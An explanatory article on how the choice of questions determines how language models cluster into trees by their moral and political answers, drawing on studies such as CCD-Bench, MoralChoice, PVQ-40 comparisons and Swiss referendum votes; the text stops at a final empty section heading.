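# How the choice of questions shapes the grouping of language models by their values

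## From answers to a tree of models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, differ in how they answer questions about right and wrong, politics and how to live. To study these differences, researchers put the same questions to many models, turn each model's answers into numbers, and group the models whose numbers are closest. They often draw the result as a tree, or dendrogram, with each model at the tip of a branch. The branches of the most similar models join first, and the resulting groups join further up. Biologists draw species this way, and some of the methods used for language models come from genetics.

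A company that wants to replace one model with a cheaper one may check whether the two are close together on the tree, and a researcher may look for signs that a developer's training gives all its models a common outlook. But the grouping depends on which questions the researcher asked. A different set of questions can change it completely, even if no model changes its answer to any question.

### Profile, distance, linkage

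The researcher puts the same list of items, called the question set, to every model in the comparison. Each answer is coded as a number, for example 1 for yes and 0 for no, or a rating from 1 to 10. The researcher needs a separate rule for handling refusals to answer. A model's list of numbers is its value profile. The researcher can keep every item separate in the profile or average the items that belong to one value, such as tradition or security.

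The next step is to compute a distance between each pair of models. The simplest distance is the share of items that the two models answer differently, which ranges from 0 if they agree on every item to 1 if they agree on none. Seventeen models make 136 pairs, so this step produces a table of 136 distances, and the tree is drawn from that table.

To draw the tree, a program starts with each model in its own group. It joins the two closest groups into one and repeats this until all the models are in a single group. The rule for measuring the distance between groups is called the linkage. Average linkage takes the mean of all distances between a member of one group and a member of the other. The height at which two branches meet shows the distance between the groups they represent.

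The main alternative is neighbour joining, which the geneticists Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei published in 1987. It corrects the distance between two models for how far each is from all the others, so an unusual model can still be placed beside its nearest relative. The branches have unequal lengths, and the tree has no root, so it doesn't show which end is the oldest.

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2025) applied all of these steps to 17 widely used models. They adapted 2,182 dilemmas on topics such as work, family and education from CDEval, an earlier set of questions about culture, and had an OpenAI model write ten possible answers to each. Each answer reflected the outlook of a different region, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia, without naming the region. A model's profile is the percentage of dilemmas on which it picked each region's answer. Every model picked the Nordic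 answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet.

The distance between two models is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of percentages differ. It is the sum, over the ten regions, of ½ × (P − Q) × log(P/Q), where P and Q are the two models' shares for a region. A region that both models pick equally often adds nothing. The Nordic gap between command-r and Claude 4 Sonnet adds about 0.047, using natural logarithms.

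Average linkage then produced a tree that mostly groups the models by company. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 join at a distance of 0.0033, and Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 at 0.0103. But Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 join at 0.0032, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 join only at 0.0398, more than ten times that distance.

Rahman and Salam compare overall percentages, so two models that pick the Nordic answer on entirely different dilemmas would count as identical if their totals matched. A distance calculated item by item would separate them. Both measurements are legitimate, but the first compares the models' general leanings, while the second tests whether they would give the same person the same advice.

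### Choosing items is choosing weights

The share of items that two models answer differently is an average. Write d₁ for the disagreement on the first item (0 if the two models answer alike, 1 if they don't), d₂ for the disagreement on the second, and so on. The distance between the models is then

distance = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. In the plain share, every item has the weight 1/n. Nobody has to set these weights by hand for them to exist. Leaving an item out gives it a weight of zero, and asking the same thing twice in different words gives that one disagreement a double weight, which is the trouble with redundant items.

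An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Developers A and B each offer a large model (A1 and B1) and a small one (A2 and B2). A researcher asks all four models ten yes/no questions. On six of them, the large models answer yes and the small ones answer no. On the other four, A's models answer yes and B's models answer no.

| Items | A1 (large) | A2 (small) | B1 (large) | B2 (small) |
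|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six size items | yes | no | yes | no |
| Four developer items | yes | yes | no | no |

The two large models disagree only on the developer items, which are four of the ten, so their distance is 0.4. The two small models are also 0.4 apart. Two models from the same developer disagree only on the six size items, so their distance is 0.6. A1 and B2 differ in both size and developer, as do A2 and B1, so each pair disagrees on all ten items and has a distance of 1.

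The program therefore joins A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, both at a distance of 0.4. The four distances between models in different groups are 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, so the two groups join at the mean, 0.8. The resulting tree has one branch for the large models and one for the small models.

Now the researcher drops two of the size items and writes two more developer items. Nothing about the models has changed.

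| Pair | In common | Six size items, four developer items | Four size items, six developer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–B1 and A2–B2 | size | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A1–A2 and B1–B2 | developer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A1–B2 and A2–B1 | neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The tree now has one branch for each developer. With five items of each kind, pairs of models of the same size and pairs from the same developer tie at 0.5, so the grouping may depend only on the order of the models in the data file.

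The tree also hides the similarity between models from the same developer, which the table still shows. In the tree by size, A1 meets both A2 and B2 at 0.8, although it agrees with A2 on four items and with B2 on none. This happens because a tree can nest the models in only one way, and averaging hides the other grouping. Neighbour joining doesn't help, because it gives the same two groups and the same 0.8. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024), which uses neighbour joining on the text that models produce, treats the tree as a visual aid for much the same reason and refers readers to the full table of similarities.

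Adding items from the same source does not solve the problem. Yax and colleagues found that their similarity tables varied less from one set of prompts to another as the sets grew, and they settled on 128 prompts, each put to a model 32 times, as a good balance between precision and the number of queries. Larger sets reduce the effect of chance but do not change the mix of items. If 60% of the items in a pool divide the models by size, ten thousand items from that pool will again give 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, with more confidence.

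Some distances, such as correlations and the measure in *CCD-Bench*, are not averages of disagreements, but researchers still compute them from totals over the items, so the mix of items affects these distances too. In *CCD-Bench*, the models picked the Nordic answer on 23.9% of the dilemmas about family and 15.6% of those about lifestyle, so a set with more family dilemmas would have shifted every model's profile. That would not necessarily have changed the tree much, since profiles that all shift together can stay the same distance apart.

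In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) built one tree of models from 19 moral topics in the World Values Survey and another from eight in a Pew Research Center survey. They measured how strongly about twenty models, many of them old or small, leaned towards calling each behaviour acceptable in each country. The distance between two models is 1 minus the correlation between their scores. In the World Values Survey tree, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 sit close together. In the Pew tree, GPT-2 joins at a low height with Gemma, a much later model from Google.

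That work has two limitations. The prompts concern what people in a given country accept, so the profiles reflect how a model describes national attitudes more than any values of its own. Mohammadi and colleagues also scored the open models from their word probabilities but had to ask GPT-4o for a number directly, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of score. GPT-4o is still included in the World Values Survey tree, and the difference in scoring could fully explain why it joins the other models only near the top.

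Both halves of the invented split, size and developer, have some basis. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) groups models by how they mark students' programming work, and finds that Google's Gemini models group together because they mark generously. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind, calls it narrow, and notes that full-size models in the grading work differed from the same vendor's "mini" and "nano" versions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that Claude models were not particularly consistent with one another on questions from the European Social Survey. A tree may or may not show a developer group, meaning the models that one company has released. When a values tree does show one, it may have a cause other than values, since models also grouped by company when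 marking homework, which has little to do with values.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Asking about everything does not remove the need to choose questions. The philosopher and physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every possible property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another. He named the result after Andersen's story of the ugly duckling.

With four models, the proof only requires counting. A yes/no question produces a pattern of four answers, one for each model, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. Two models, say A1 and B2, can agree by both answering yes or both answering no, and in each case the other two models can answer in four ways. So A1 and B2 agree on 8 of the 16 patterns and disagree on the other 8. The same is true of every other pair, including A1 and A2. A question set that contains each pattern exactly once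 therefore puts all pairs at a distance of 0.5, and no pair is closer than any other.

The ten items in the example use only two of these patterns. A third way to divide the four models into pairs puts A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. This division has no obvious name, so nobody is likely to look for questions that produce it, but a set made up mostly of such questions would put A's large model next to B's small one.

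Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later grouped the theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that fits emeralds as well as "green" does until some chosen date. In both cases the conclusion depends on which predicates one is willing to count. Goodman made the counting argument himself, in terms of classes. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, explains that the count leads to the conclusion that everything is equally alike only if one grants that every possible predicate picks out a genuine property and that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share.

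The philosophers of biology James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, whom Blumson quotes, come close to accepting the conclusion when they call classifying by overall similarity hopeless. Blumson finds the conclusion absurd and looks for the faulty step. He argues that the obvious repair, trimming the list of properties, fails in several well-motivated versions. David Armstrong's version would, by Blumson's analysis, leave each thing with at most one property, so any two different things would resemble each other to degree zero. Blumson instead keeps the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are.

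Models have no grouping until someone selects or weights the items. A researcher who claims to have measured how similar models are "overall" has used weights without stating them. Some selections are still better than others. Suppose a hospital wants to replace the model that answers its patients' questions. If it draws its items from the questions patients have sent, in proportion to how often they sent them, the distances between models will estimate how often a change of model would change the advice. If the resulting tree groups the models by size, then size is what matters for this hospital, even if a set of political questions would have grouped them differently.

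Yax and colleagues also describe their selection of prompts as "somehow arbitrary" and add that geneticists, too, work with chosen genes. They wanted to tell models apart, so they looked for text that different models complete in moderately different ways. This is a good reason for choosing prompts to identify models, but a study of how much models agree would need a different one, because selecting prompts for moderate disagreement partly determines the result.

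### Similar answers, shared training, shared descent

Two models can share a branch without being related by descent, even though the diagrams look like family trees. A shared branch may support any of three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the two models gave similar answers to these items. A stronger claim is that they learned from the same material, such as the same web pages or the same guidelines for the people who rated their answers. The strongest is descent, meaning that one model began as a copy of the other, or both began as copies of a common ancestor, and further training then changed the copy. Models related by descent form a model family.

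The profiles are directly relevant only to the first claim. *PhyloLM* contains a clear case of models that are alike without one descending from another. Its tree mixes Meta's OPT, EleutherAI's Pythia and one of the Falcon models, though separate teams built them. The models share a source of training data, since each team used its own version of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

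A tree can be checked against the models' true descent where that descent is recorded. Yax and colleagues took five models with a published ancestry going back to Mistral 7B, and neighbour joining recovered the true branching exactly from prompts about mathematics. With prompts about computer code, it recovered the same branching but put the root in the wrong place. Unlike most ancestral species, ancestral models still exist and are in the sample. Whatever the prompts, the method therefore puts Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch beside its own descendants, when it belongs at the fork below them.

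Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, did this on a larger scale, with 305 models from 153 organisations. They turned each model's replies to 600 prompts into one short list of numbers and drew a tree by neighbour joining. To test whether the numbers reveal descent, they took 83 pairs of models that the model-sharing site Hugging Face documents as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It was right about 92% of the time. Guessing that two models are related whenever the same organisation released them was right only 59% of the time, where a coin toss would get 50%, and it found just a third of the documented pairs. Most documented descent in this sample crosses company lines, often because one group publishes a model and others adapt it. A developer group is a poor stand-in for a family. (The 92% belongs to the classifier. The tree itself they compared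 with known release dates and model lines by inspection.)

Wu and colleagues then replaced the prompts with strings of random words, and the classifier did as well as before, at about 95%. A model's descent therefore affects how it responds to almost anything, including meaningless text. If a tree built from answers to moral questions places related models side by side, that does not show that the questions measured values, because responses to nonsense would also have helped to identify the relatives.

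Wu and colleagues hold that an ill-suited set of prompts can hide a relationship between models but is unlikely to invent one, and they report a correlation of 0.78 between the distances from two unrelated sets of prompts. Differences in material partly explain why this result may seem to contradict the four-model example. They used full written replies, which carry far more information than a yes or a no, and drew their prompts at random from general benchmarks, with no particular division of the models in mind. Their correlation also leaves about 40% of the variation in one set of distances unexplained by the other. The agreement in the example is not invented either, since A1 and B1 do give the same answer on six items out of ten. The mistake is only in concluding from this that the two models are related.

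Some papers on value trees go beyond the first claim. Rahman and Salam suggest that alignment strategies and shared training text shape their groups more than national origin does, and Mohammadi and colleagues say that one of their groups may reflect shared training data or architecture. These are reasonable guesses, but neither paper tests them against training records. The near-identical profiles of Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 could come from a common source of training data, or from two companies separately arriving at the same mild, consensus-seeking style of advice.

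The tree can also fail to show that two models are related. If developer A trained its small model, A2, on the answers of its large model, A1, then A2 would derive more from A1 than from any other model in the comparison. With six size items and four developer items, the tree would still place A2 next to B2, developer B's small model.

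## Moral dilemmas and value questionnaires

Researchers have two established ways of asking a model about values. In a moral dilemma, the model reads about a situation and chooses an action. In a value questionnaire, it rates general statements, either about itself or about what is acceptable. Psychologists and pollsters wrote most of the questionnaires for people to answer. The dilemmas are usually new, and language models helped to write many of them. Ten models can look almost identical in one format, while one of them is a clear outlier in the other.

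### Ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice

An early example is MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 short scenarios. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used it to survey 28 models. Each scenario offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as stopping the car for a pedestrian. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions are open to objection. In one of these, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

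A model's answer can change with the wording of the question, so Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions. They drew ten answers to each form of an ambiguous scenario. From these they calculated what they call the marginal action likelihood:

pᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₆) / 6

Here sᵢ₁ is the share of valid answers to the first form of scenario i that choose the first action, sᵢ₂ is the share for the second form, and so on. A model's value profile lists these likelihoods, one for each scenario. The agreement between two models is the Pearson correlation of their profiles, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

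Scherrer and colleagues clustered the models on the ambiguous scenarios, since most models chose the commonsense action in the clear ones. They also left out any model whose answers varied too much between question forms, or whose answers to a single question form typically split more evenly than about 80 to 20. The tree therefore shows only models with fairly consistent preferences.

The remaining models formed two clusters, a commercial one with models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI, and a mixed one with the open models and two closed models from AI21 Labs. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed most closely within the commercial cluster. Every pair among these four correlated at 0.75 or more, and none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in the mixed cluster. All four leaned strongly towards refusing to help the mother die, and leaned towards continuing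 a revolution that would lead to some deaths and free many other people.

So closed models tended to agree in ambiguous cases, but ownership doesn't explain the whole split. AI21's closed models were in the mixed cluster, and Google had models in both clusters because its open Flan-T5 was in the mixed one. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the cause is fine-tuning on human preferences, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its further training. Most of the developers in the commercial cluster used this step, while the open models had been fine-tuned only on academic datasets. AI21 and Google had not disclosed enough about their own models to confirm or rule out this explanation.

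*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the explanations models give for their moral choices. Small models trained on human preferences shared a recognisable moral vocabulary with much larger models from the same family, while models tuned for programming had a sparser one. Vocabulary is weaker evidence of a model's values than its choices are, because two models can use the same words to recommend opposite actions.

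### Ten models, two instruments

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same ten models a set of dilemmas and a questionnaire. Both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes human motivation with ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (a concern for all people and for nature).

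The questionnaire was the PVQ-40, in which respondents rate 40 short descriptions of people from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"). For the dilemmas, Huang and colleagues built VALACT-15K from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit, 600 each on careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every request, one for each value. Huang and colleagues then divided each request's twenty actions into five questions, for a total of 15,000. Each question had four options, each standing for a different value.

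A model's profile on either instrument is a list of ten numbers, one for each value. For the PVQ-40, each number is the model's mean rating on that value minus its mean rating over all the items. For the scenarios, each number is the share of questions on which the model picked that value, minus the 10% expected from random choice.

On the scenarios, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. On the PVQ-40 questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the other models at 0.70 on average, while all other pairs were above 0.85. If distance is 1 minus the correlation, Gemini is on average 0.30 from the other models on the questionnaire, while no two models are more than about 0.01 apart on the scenarios. A program would still draw a tree from the scenario distances, but its branches would depend on differences of 0.01 or less. As with the percentages in *CCD-Bench*, models with matching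 totals can also disagree on individual questions.

The sample contains one model from each of ten companies, so neither instrument could have grouped models by developer. Either could have separated the five American models from the five Chinese ones, but neither did. Huang and colleagues also computed a profile for each model in each of the five subject areas and projected all fifty profiles onto a plane. The points clustered by subject more than by company, with relationships and ethics in one compact cluster and careers, money and education in the other.

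The answer options may explain part of this uniformity. In the one question that Huang and colleagues print, a mother is upset that her ex-husband did not consult her before deciding to take their three-year-old to his new partner's house. She can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to revisit their agreement, concentrate on the child's enjoyment of the day, or remind her ex of the family's traditions. Most advisers would probably suggest the meeting, whatever their own values. If many questions have one option that is better advice than the others, the totals will be similar for reasons that have little to do with values.

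The human results fit this interpretation. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed their attention checks. Individuals differed widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98, but the average of the 47 people correlated with the average of the models at 0.99 on the scenarios. Some of the variation between individuals must be due to chance, because each answered only about 110 questions and so had roughly 43 opportunities to pick any given value. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, and a person who answered that many would also have a much steadier profile.

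The two writers, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, were also among the ten models tested. Huang and colleagues checked whether four models preferred one writer to the other and found no preference. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but the check could not detect a style shared by both writers that appeals to all ten models.

### Why the two instruments disagree

Models' PVQ-40 profiles correlated weakly with their scenario profiles, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Because each profile covers only ten values, a correlation of 0.32 could easily arise by chance.

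Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found almost the same figure with a different method in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave eight open models the PVQ-40 and measured the probability each model assigned to 520 prewritten replies to 104 real queries. Earlier tests with human raters had linked many of these replies to particular values. The ranking of the ten values on the PVQ-40 correlated at 0.31 with the ranking from the reply probabilities, compared with 0.74 between the PVQ-40 and its shorter version, the PVQ-21. People's questionnaire profiles did help to predict which replies they would identify with, so the two instruments measure at least partly related things.

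Song and colleagues attribute the gap partly to words in the questionnaire's items that reveal the value under test, which allows a model to recognise the value and give the socially approved rating. When they rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, the models answered items on the same value less consistently. In at least two of the five prompts that Huang and colleagues used for the PVQ-40, even the instructions mentioned Schwartz's values.

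Even a large gap between questionnaire and everyday replies would leave the distances between models, and so their grouping, unchanged if it shifted every model's profile in the same way. Song and colleagues found few such common shifts. Power rose and hedonism fell in all eight models, but most other values rose in some models and fell in others. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model to −0.08 for the smaller of two Qwen 3 models. A tree built from the questionnaire could therefore group models whose everyday replies differ.

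In both comparisons, the subject matter changed along with the format. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used the same situations for every format. It took 5,144 situations from four collections, including the 680 ambiguous ones in MoralChoice, and had models rate each possible response on its own, choose between responses, and answer in their own words. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but preferred a different response in all eight direct comparisons. When answering in its own words, it focused on legal options and safety.

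Across the 17 models or model versions with complete data, the median correlation between value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. This suggests that the difference between rating and choosing explains only part of the gap between the PVQ-40 and VALACT-15K. Much of the rest may arise because models describe themselves in the PVQ-40 and give advice in VALACT-15K.

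The evidence for this is modest. Ratings and choices in *STONIC* concern the same written options, which makes them more likely to agree. An automatic scorer derived the values from the texts, but it found too little usable material for Chetvergov and colleagues to claim a shared profile for any single model.

### Two surveys of moral attitudes, two trees

Changing the topics while keeping the format can also rearrange a tree. Mohammadi and colleagues used the same prompt format for the World Values Survey and the Pew survey, so only the topics and the countries differed. The two lists share four topics: divorce, abortion, homosexuality and sex between unmarried people. These make up half of Pew's eight topics but about a fifth of the World Values Survey's 19. Another ten of the 19 have no counterpart in Pew's list. They concern violence, such as wife-beating and terrorism, or dishonesty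 over money and property, such as bribery and cheating on taxes.

Besides the GPT-2 family, the World Values Survey tree groups Bloom with a small OPT model and Llama 3 8B, and Dolly with two sizes of Qwen. In the Pew tree, apart from GPT-2 and Gemma, Mohammadi and colleagues single out a close group of Llama 2, Falcon 3 and GPT-NeoX. They call the two trees similar in structure but name no close pair that appears in both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are among the models that join only near the top of the World Values Survey tree, yet they correlate strongly on the Pew topics.

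GPT-2 models of different sizes also differ more from one another on the Pew topics than on the World Values Survey topics. Their correlations with human answers range from 0.01 to 0.21 on the World Values Survey topics and from −0.26 to 0.16 on the Pew topics, where the largest version has the lowest correlation.

The topics may not explain all of this movement. Bloom has a World Values Survey result but no Pew result, so its group cannot be compared across the two trees, and removing even one model can change how the others cluster. Many of the older models also had almost no correlation with human answers on either survey. If their scores are mostly noise, their neighbours in the tree will change between surveys regardless of the topics.

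### Closed models near one human type

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used far more of the World Values Survey, putting 242 of its items to 106 models. They repeated each item in 625 settings that varied in economic situation, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. To score the answers on Schwartz's ten values, they marked each item as counting for a value, against it or not at all. They then used the same ten values to sort the survey's human respondents into five types.

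Zhang and colleagues conclude that large closed models cluster near one human type, the "Dynamic Challenger", while smaller open models are scattered. People of this type score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up 10.5% of those surveyed. The paper lists the nearest type for 22 of the models, and the pattern is less clear when these are counted by developer.

| Nearest human type | OpenAI models | Other models listed as closed | Models listed as open |
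|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Challenger | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Conventional Authority | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Quiet Conformist | 0 | 0 | 6 |

All six OpenAI models are nearest to the Dynamic Challenger, but only half of the other closed models are, so the cluster of closed models in this list consists largely of OpenAI models. Of Anthropic's two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is nearest to the Dynamic Challenger and Claude Opus 4.6 to Conventional Authority. The label "closed" is also doubtful, because the column includes DeepSeek's chat model and Kimi K2, and Huang and colleagues class DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as open.

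The closed models also vary more in their distance from the average human profile, from 0.536 to 1.505, compared with 0.410 to 1.146 for the open ones. Two models can be equally far from the average in different directions, so these distances do not establish whether a cluster exists, but they do not suggest a tight one. All ten open models in the list have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so a difference between the open and closed models could come from size rather than openness.

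Gemini 2.5 Pro is the model farthest from the human average, and it also stood apart on the PVQ-40. The two questionnaires have different items, so a peculiarity of one of them probably doesn't fully explain the result. Gemini's self-descriptions may really differ from those of other models, or it may use rating scales in an unusual way. The difference disappeared in the VALACT-15K scenarios, where it only had to choose.

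### Provider groups in judgments of wrongdoing

Some instruments combine the two formats by describing a concrete act and asking for a rating. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used 116 such vignettes, which psychologists had already given to a national sample of Americans. Each describes someone breaking a social norm or violating one of six moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity or liberty. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The model rates how wrong each act is on a scale from 0 to 4.

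Kirgis tested 21 models from six companies and plotted them by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the profiles vary most. Models from the same company tended to lie near one another. OpenAI's models formed the clearest group, and along the first direction every one newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo lay to one side of all the other companies' models. Variation along this direction came mostly from the loyalty vignettes, which OpenAI's models judged especially leniently. The second direction contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty.

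The plot groups OpenAI's models together, but this grouping depends heavily on one theme, loyalty. Without the loyalty items, the questions might not separate OpenAI's models from the others nearly as well. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly, though he did not test this explanation. He names the small number of questions and responses as the greatest threat to his findings.

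Kirgis also used two scoring methods. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, he calculated an expected rating from the probabilities of the top three answers, while for the rest he averaged ten answers. This might place models from the same company closer together, but it cannot easily explain OpenAI's position, because xAI's models were scored the same way and ended up in a different position.

### What each format offers for grouping

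The case for dilemmas is strongest when the tree is meant to help people choose between models, because people ask a chatbot what to do about an ex-husband or a dying parent far more often than they ask it to rate itself. Dilemmas are also easy to produce in large numbers, so a researcher can keep each item separate, as Scherrer and colleagues did, and count how often two models would give different advice. The ten totals from VALACT-15K leave out that information, but someone could recover it from the raw answers, which Huang and colleagues have released.

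The answers to dilemmas also changed less when Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions. The scores for each value varied by 2.5% on average for the scenarios and by 9.3% for the PVQ-40. Some of the extra distance between models on the questionnaire may therefore be a response to wording. To check this, researchers could treat one model's answers to two wordings as if they came from two models. If those answers are as far apart as the answers of two real models, the tree can't reliably distinguish models at that distance.

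One drawback of dilemmas is that someone has to write the options, and a poor set can leave only one sensible answer. The order of the options also matters. Chetvergov and colleagues found that it affected choices in all 18 of the models or model versions with enough data for the test, and one of them chose the first option about 66% of the time. Small distances between models mean little unless each question is asked with its options in both orders, or at least in random order.

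Questionnaires can be designed to cover a chosen set of values. The PVQ-40 covers all ten, whereas a collection of Reddit posts covers whatever people happened to ask about. Large human samples have answered the same items, so a researcher can place models and people on one scale. A claim that a group of models is more or less traditional than the public would be hard to support without this comparison. But the claim would only describe how the models answer a questionnaire, and the results from Song and colleagues give little reason to expect the same groups when models are compared by the advice they give.

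## Political surveys and votes on concrete proposals

Before elections in several European countries, voters can fill in a voting-advice survey, which compares their views on policy with those of the parties or candidates. Researchers also give these surveys to language models, and most report that the models lean left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss survey of this kind and then asked some of them to vote on real Swiss referendum proposals. On the survey, the models looked much alike and agreed most with the left. On the referenda, most of them agreed more with the centre, and two differed from the rest by voting No on almost every proposal.

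### One narrow region on Smartvote

Barmettler used the Smartvote survey for the 2023 election to the Swiss National Council. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. He dropped eight questions about dividing up a budget, which use a different answer format, and kept 67. The possible answers to these are yes (100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) and no (0). He compared 66 models with 184 council members who had answered the same questions.

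He built a political map by running a principal component analysis on the politicians' answers alone, then placed the models on it. All 66 models fell in one narrow region to the left of parliament's centre, nearest to two moderate parties, the Green Liberals and the Centre. In four of the six parties, members varied more along the left–right direction than the models did. Country of origin did not predict a model's position (p = 0.872); shuffling the countries at random would produce differences at least as large about 87% of the time. Whether a model was open or closed made no detectable difference either (p = 0.870).

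A map built this way shows only the differences that also divide Swiss politicians. If Chinese and American models disagreed on a question on which the Swiss parties agree, the map would barely show it. Barmettler also compared 19 flagship models with each other, and their mean agreement was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians of the same party. He computes agreement between models and parties from squared differences, so the difference between "yes" and "no" counts 16 times as much as the difference between "yes" and "rather yes". If the 92.3% comes from the same formula, two models with that score could answer "yes" and "no" on about 8% of the questions, or "rather yes" and "rather no" on about 31%. A tree could still separate such models into groups.

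### The same models on 48 referenda

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year and receive an official booklet about each one. Barmettler asked nine flagship models to vote yes or no on 48 proposals put to voters between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, the models read only the booklet's short summary, in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

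For each model, he measured how often its votes matched each party's official recommendation, then correlated this agreement with the party's place on the left–right scale. The correlation is −1 if agreement falls steadily from the leftmost party to the rightmost and +1 if it rises steadily. The average correlation was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, and all eight models had a higher correlation on the referenda.

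Five of the models now agreed most with the Centre party, and none of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant, so the models had not moved from the left to the right. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but agreement with the centre-right FDP fell by only 6.

Whether the models keep their positions relative to one another matters more for grouping them. Barmettler found that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it sided more with the left or the right on the referenda (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. The models are also so close together on Smartvote that small errors could change their order.

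Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but reject many specific bills once the trade-offs are clear. However, the minimum-wage question already names a specific amount. The two instruments also differ in other ways. Smartvote has a four-point scale, its party positions came from the members' own answers, and its prompts included arguments for and against. The referenda had only yes and no as options, their party positions came from official recommendations, and their summaries did not include those arguments. Barmettler argues that a change of scale alone could not reverse the direction of the correlation, but he concedes that he cannot fully separate its effect from a real change in the models' behaviour. Asking the same eight models the Smartvote questions with only yes and no as options would help separate the two.

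### Two models that vote No

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and the French company Mistral's model voted yes on 8. The direction of the proposal made little difference. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals for progressive changes and 94% of those for conservative ones. For Mistral's model, the figures were 78% and 88%. Barmettler concludes that both models are averse to change rather than left- or right-wing.

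These totals alone determine part of the tree. Grok and Mistral can disagree on at most 11 of the 48 proposals (23%), even if they never voted yes on the same one. GPT-5.4 voted yes on 23 proposals, so it must disagree with Grok on at least 20 (42%) and with Mistral on at least 15 (31%). The other five models also voted yes too often to be within 23% of either. A tree that uses average linkage and the share of differing votes would therefore pair Grok with Mistral, whatever the proposals were about. Someone who saw only the tree could interpret this pairing as a sign of a shared political outlook.

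Even aversion to change may be the wrong explanation, because the pattern depends on the language. Barmettler repeated the test in Switzerland's other national languages, using the official translations of the booklets.

| Share of yes votes | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Grok | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Mistral | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |
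| Llama | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |

Mistral's 82% in Romansh rests on only about 28 answers. Even so, Grok and Mistral, which are very close in German, must disagree on more than half of the Romansh proposals they both answered. In Italian, the outlier is Meta's Llama, which approved almost everything. A model with a settled aversion to change should show it in every language. Researchers could test for this aversion by also asking each question in reverse, for example whether Switzerland should keep its present law. A model averse to change would then answer yes, while one that merely tends to answer no would still answer no.

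Memorized vote results could also create false groups. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 proposals and another model did so on 46, so they can differ on at most three. If both had learned the results from news reports, they would form a tight pair even without sharing any values. Barmettler checked whether models matched the majority less often on votes held after their release and found no significant drop. But the two models for which he gives figures, Llama and Cohere's Command A, had only eight such votes each.

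### Rating political figures

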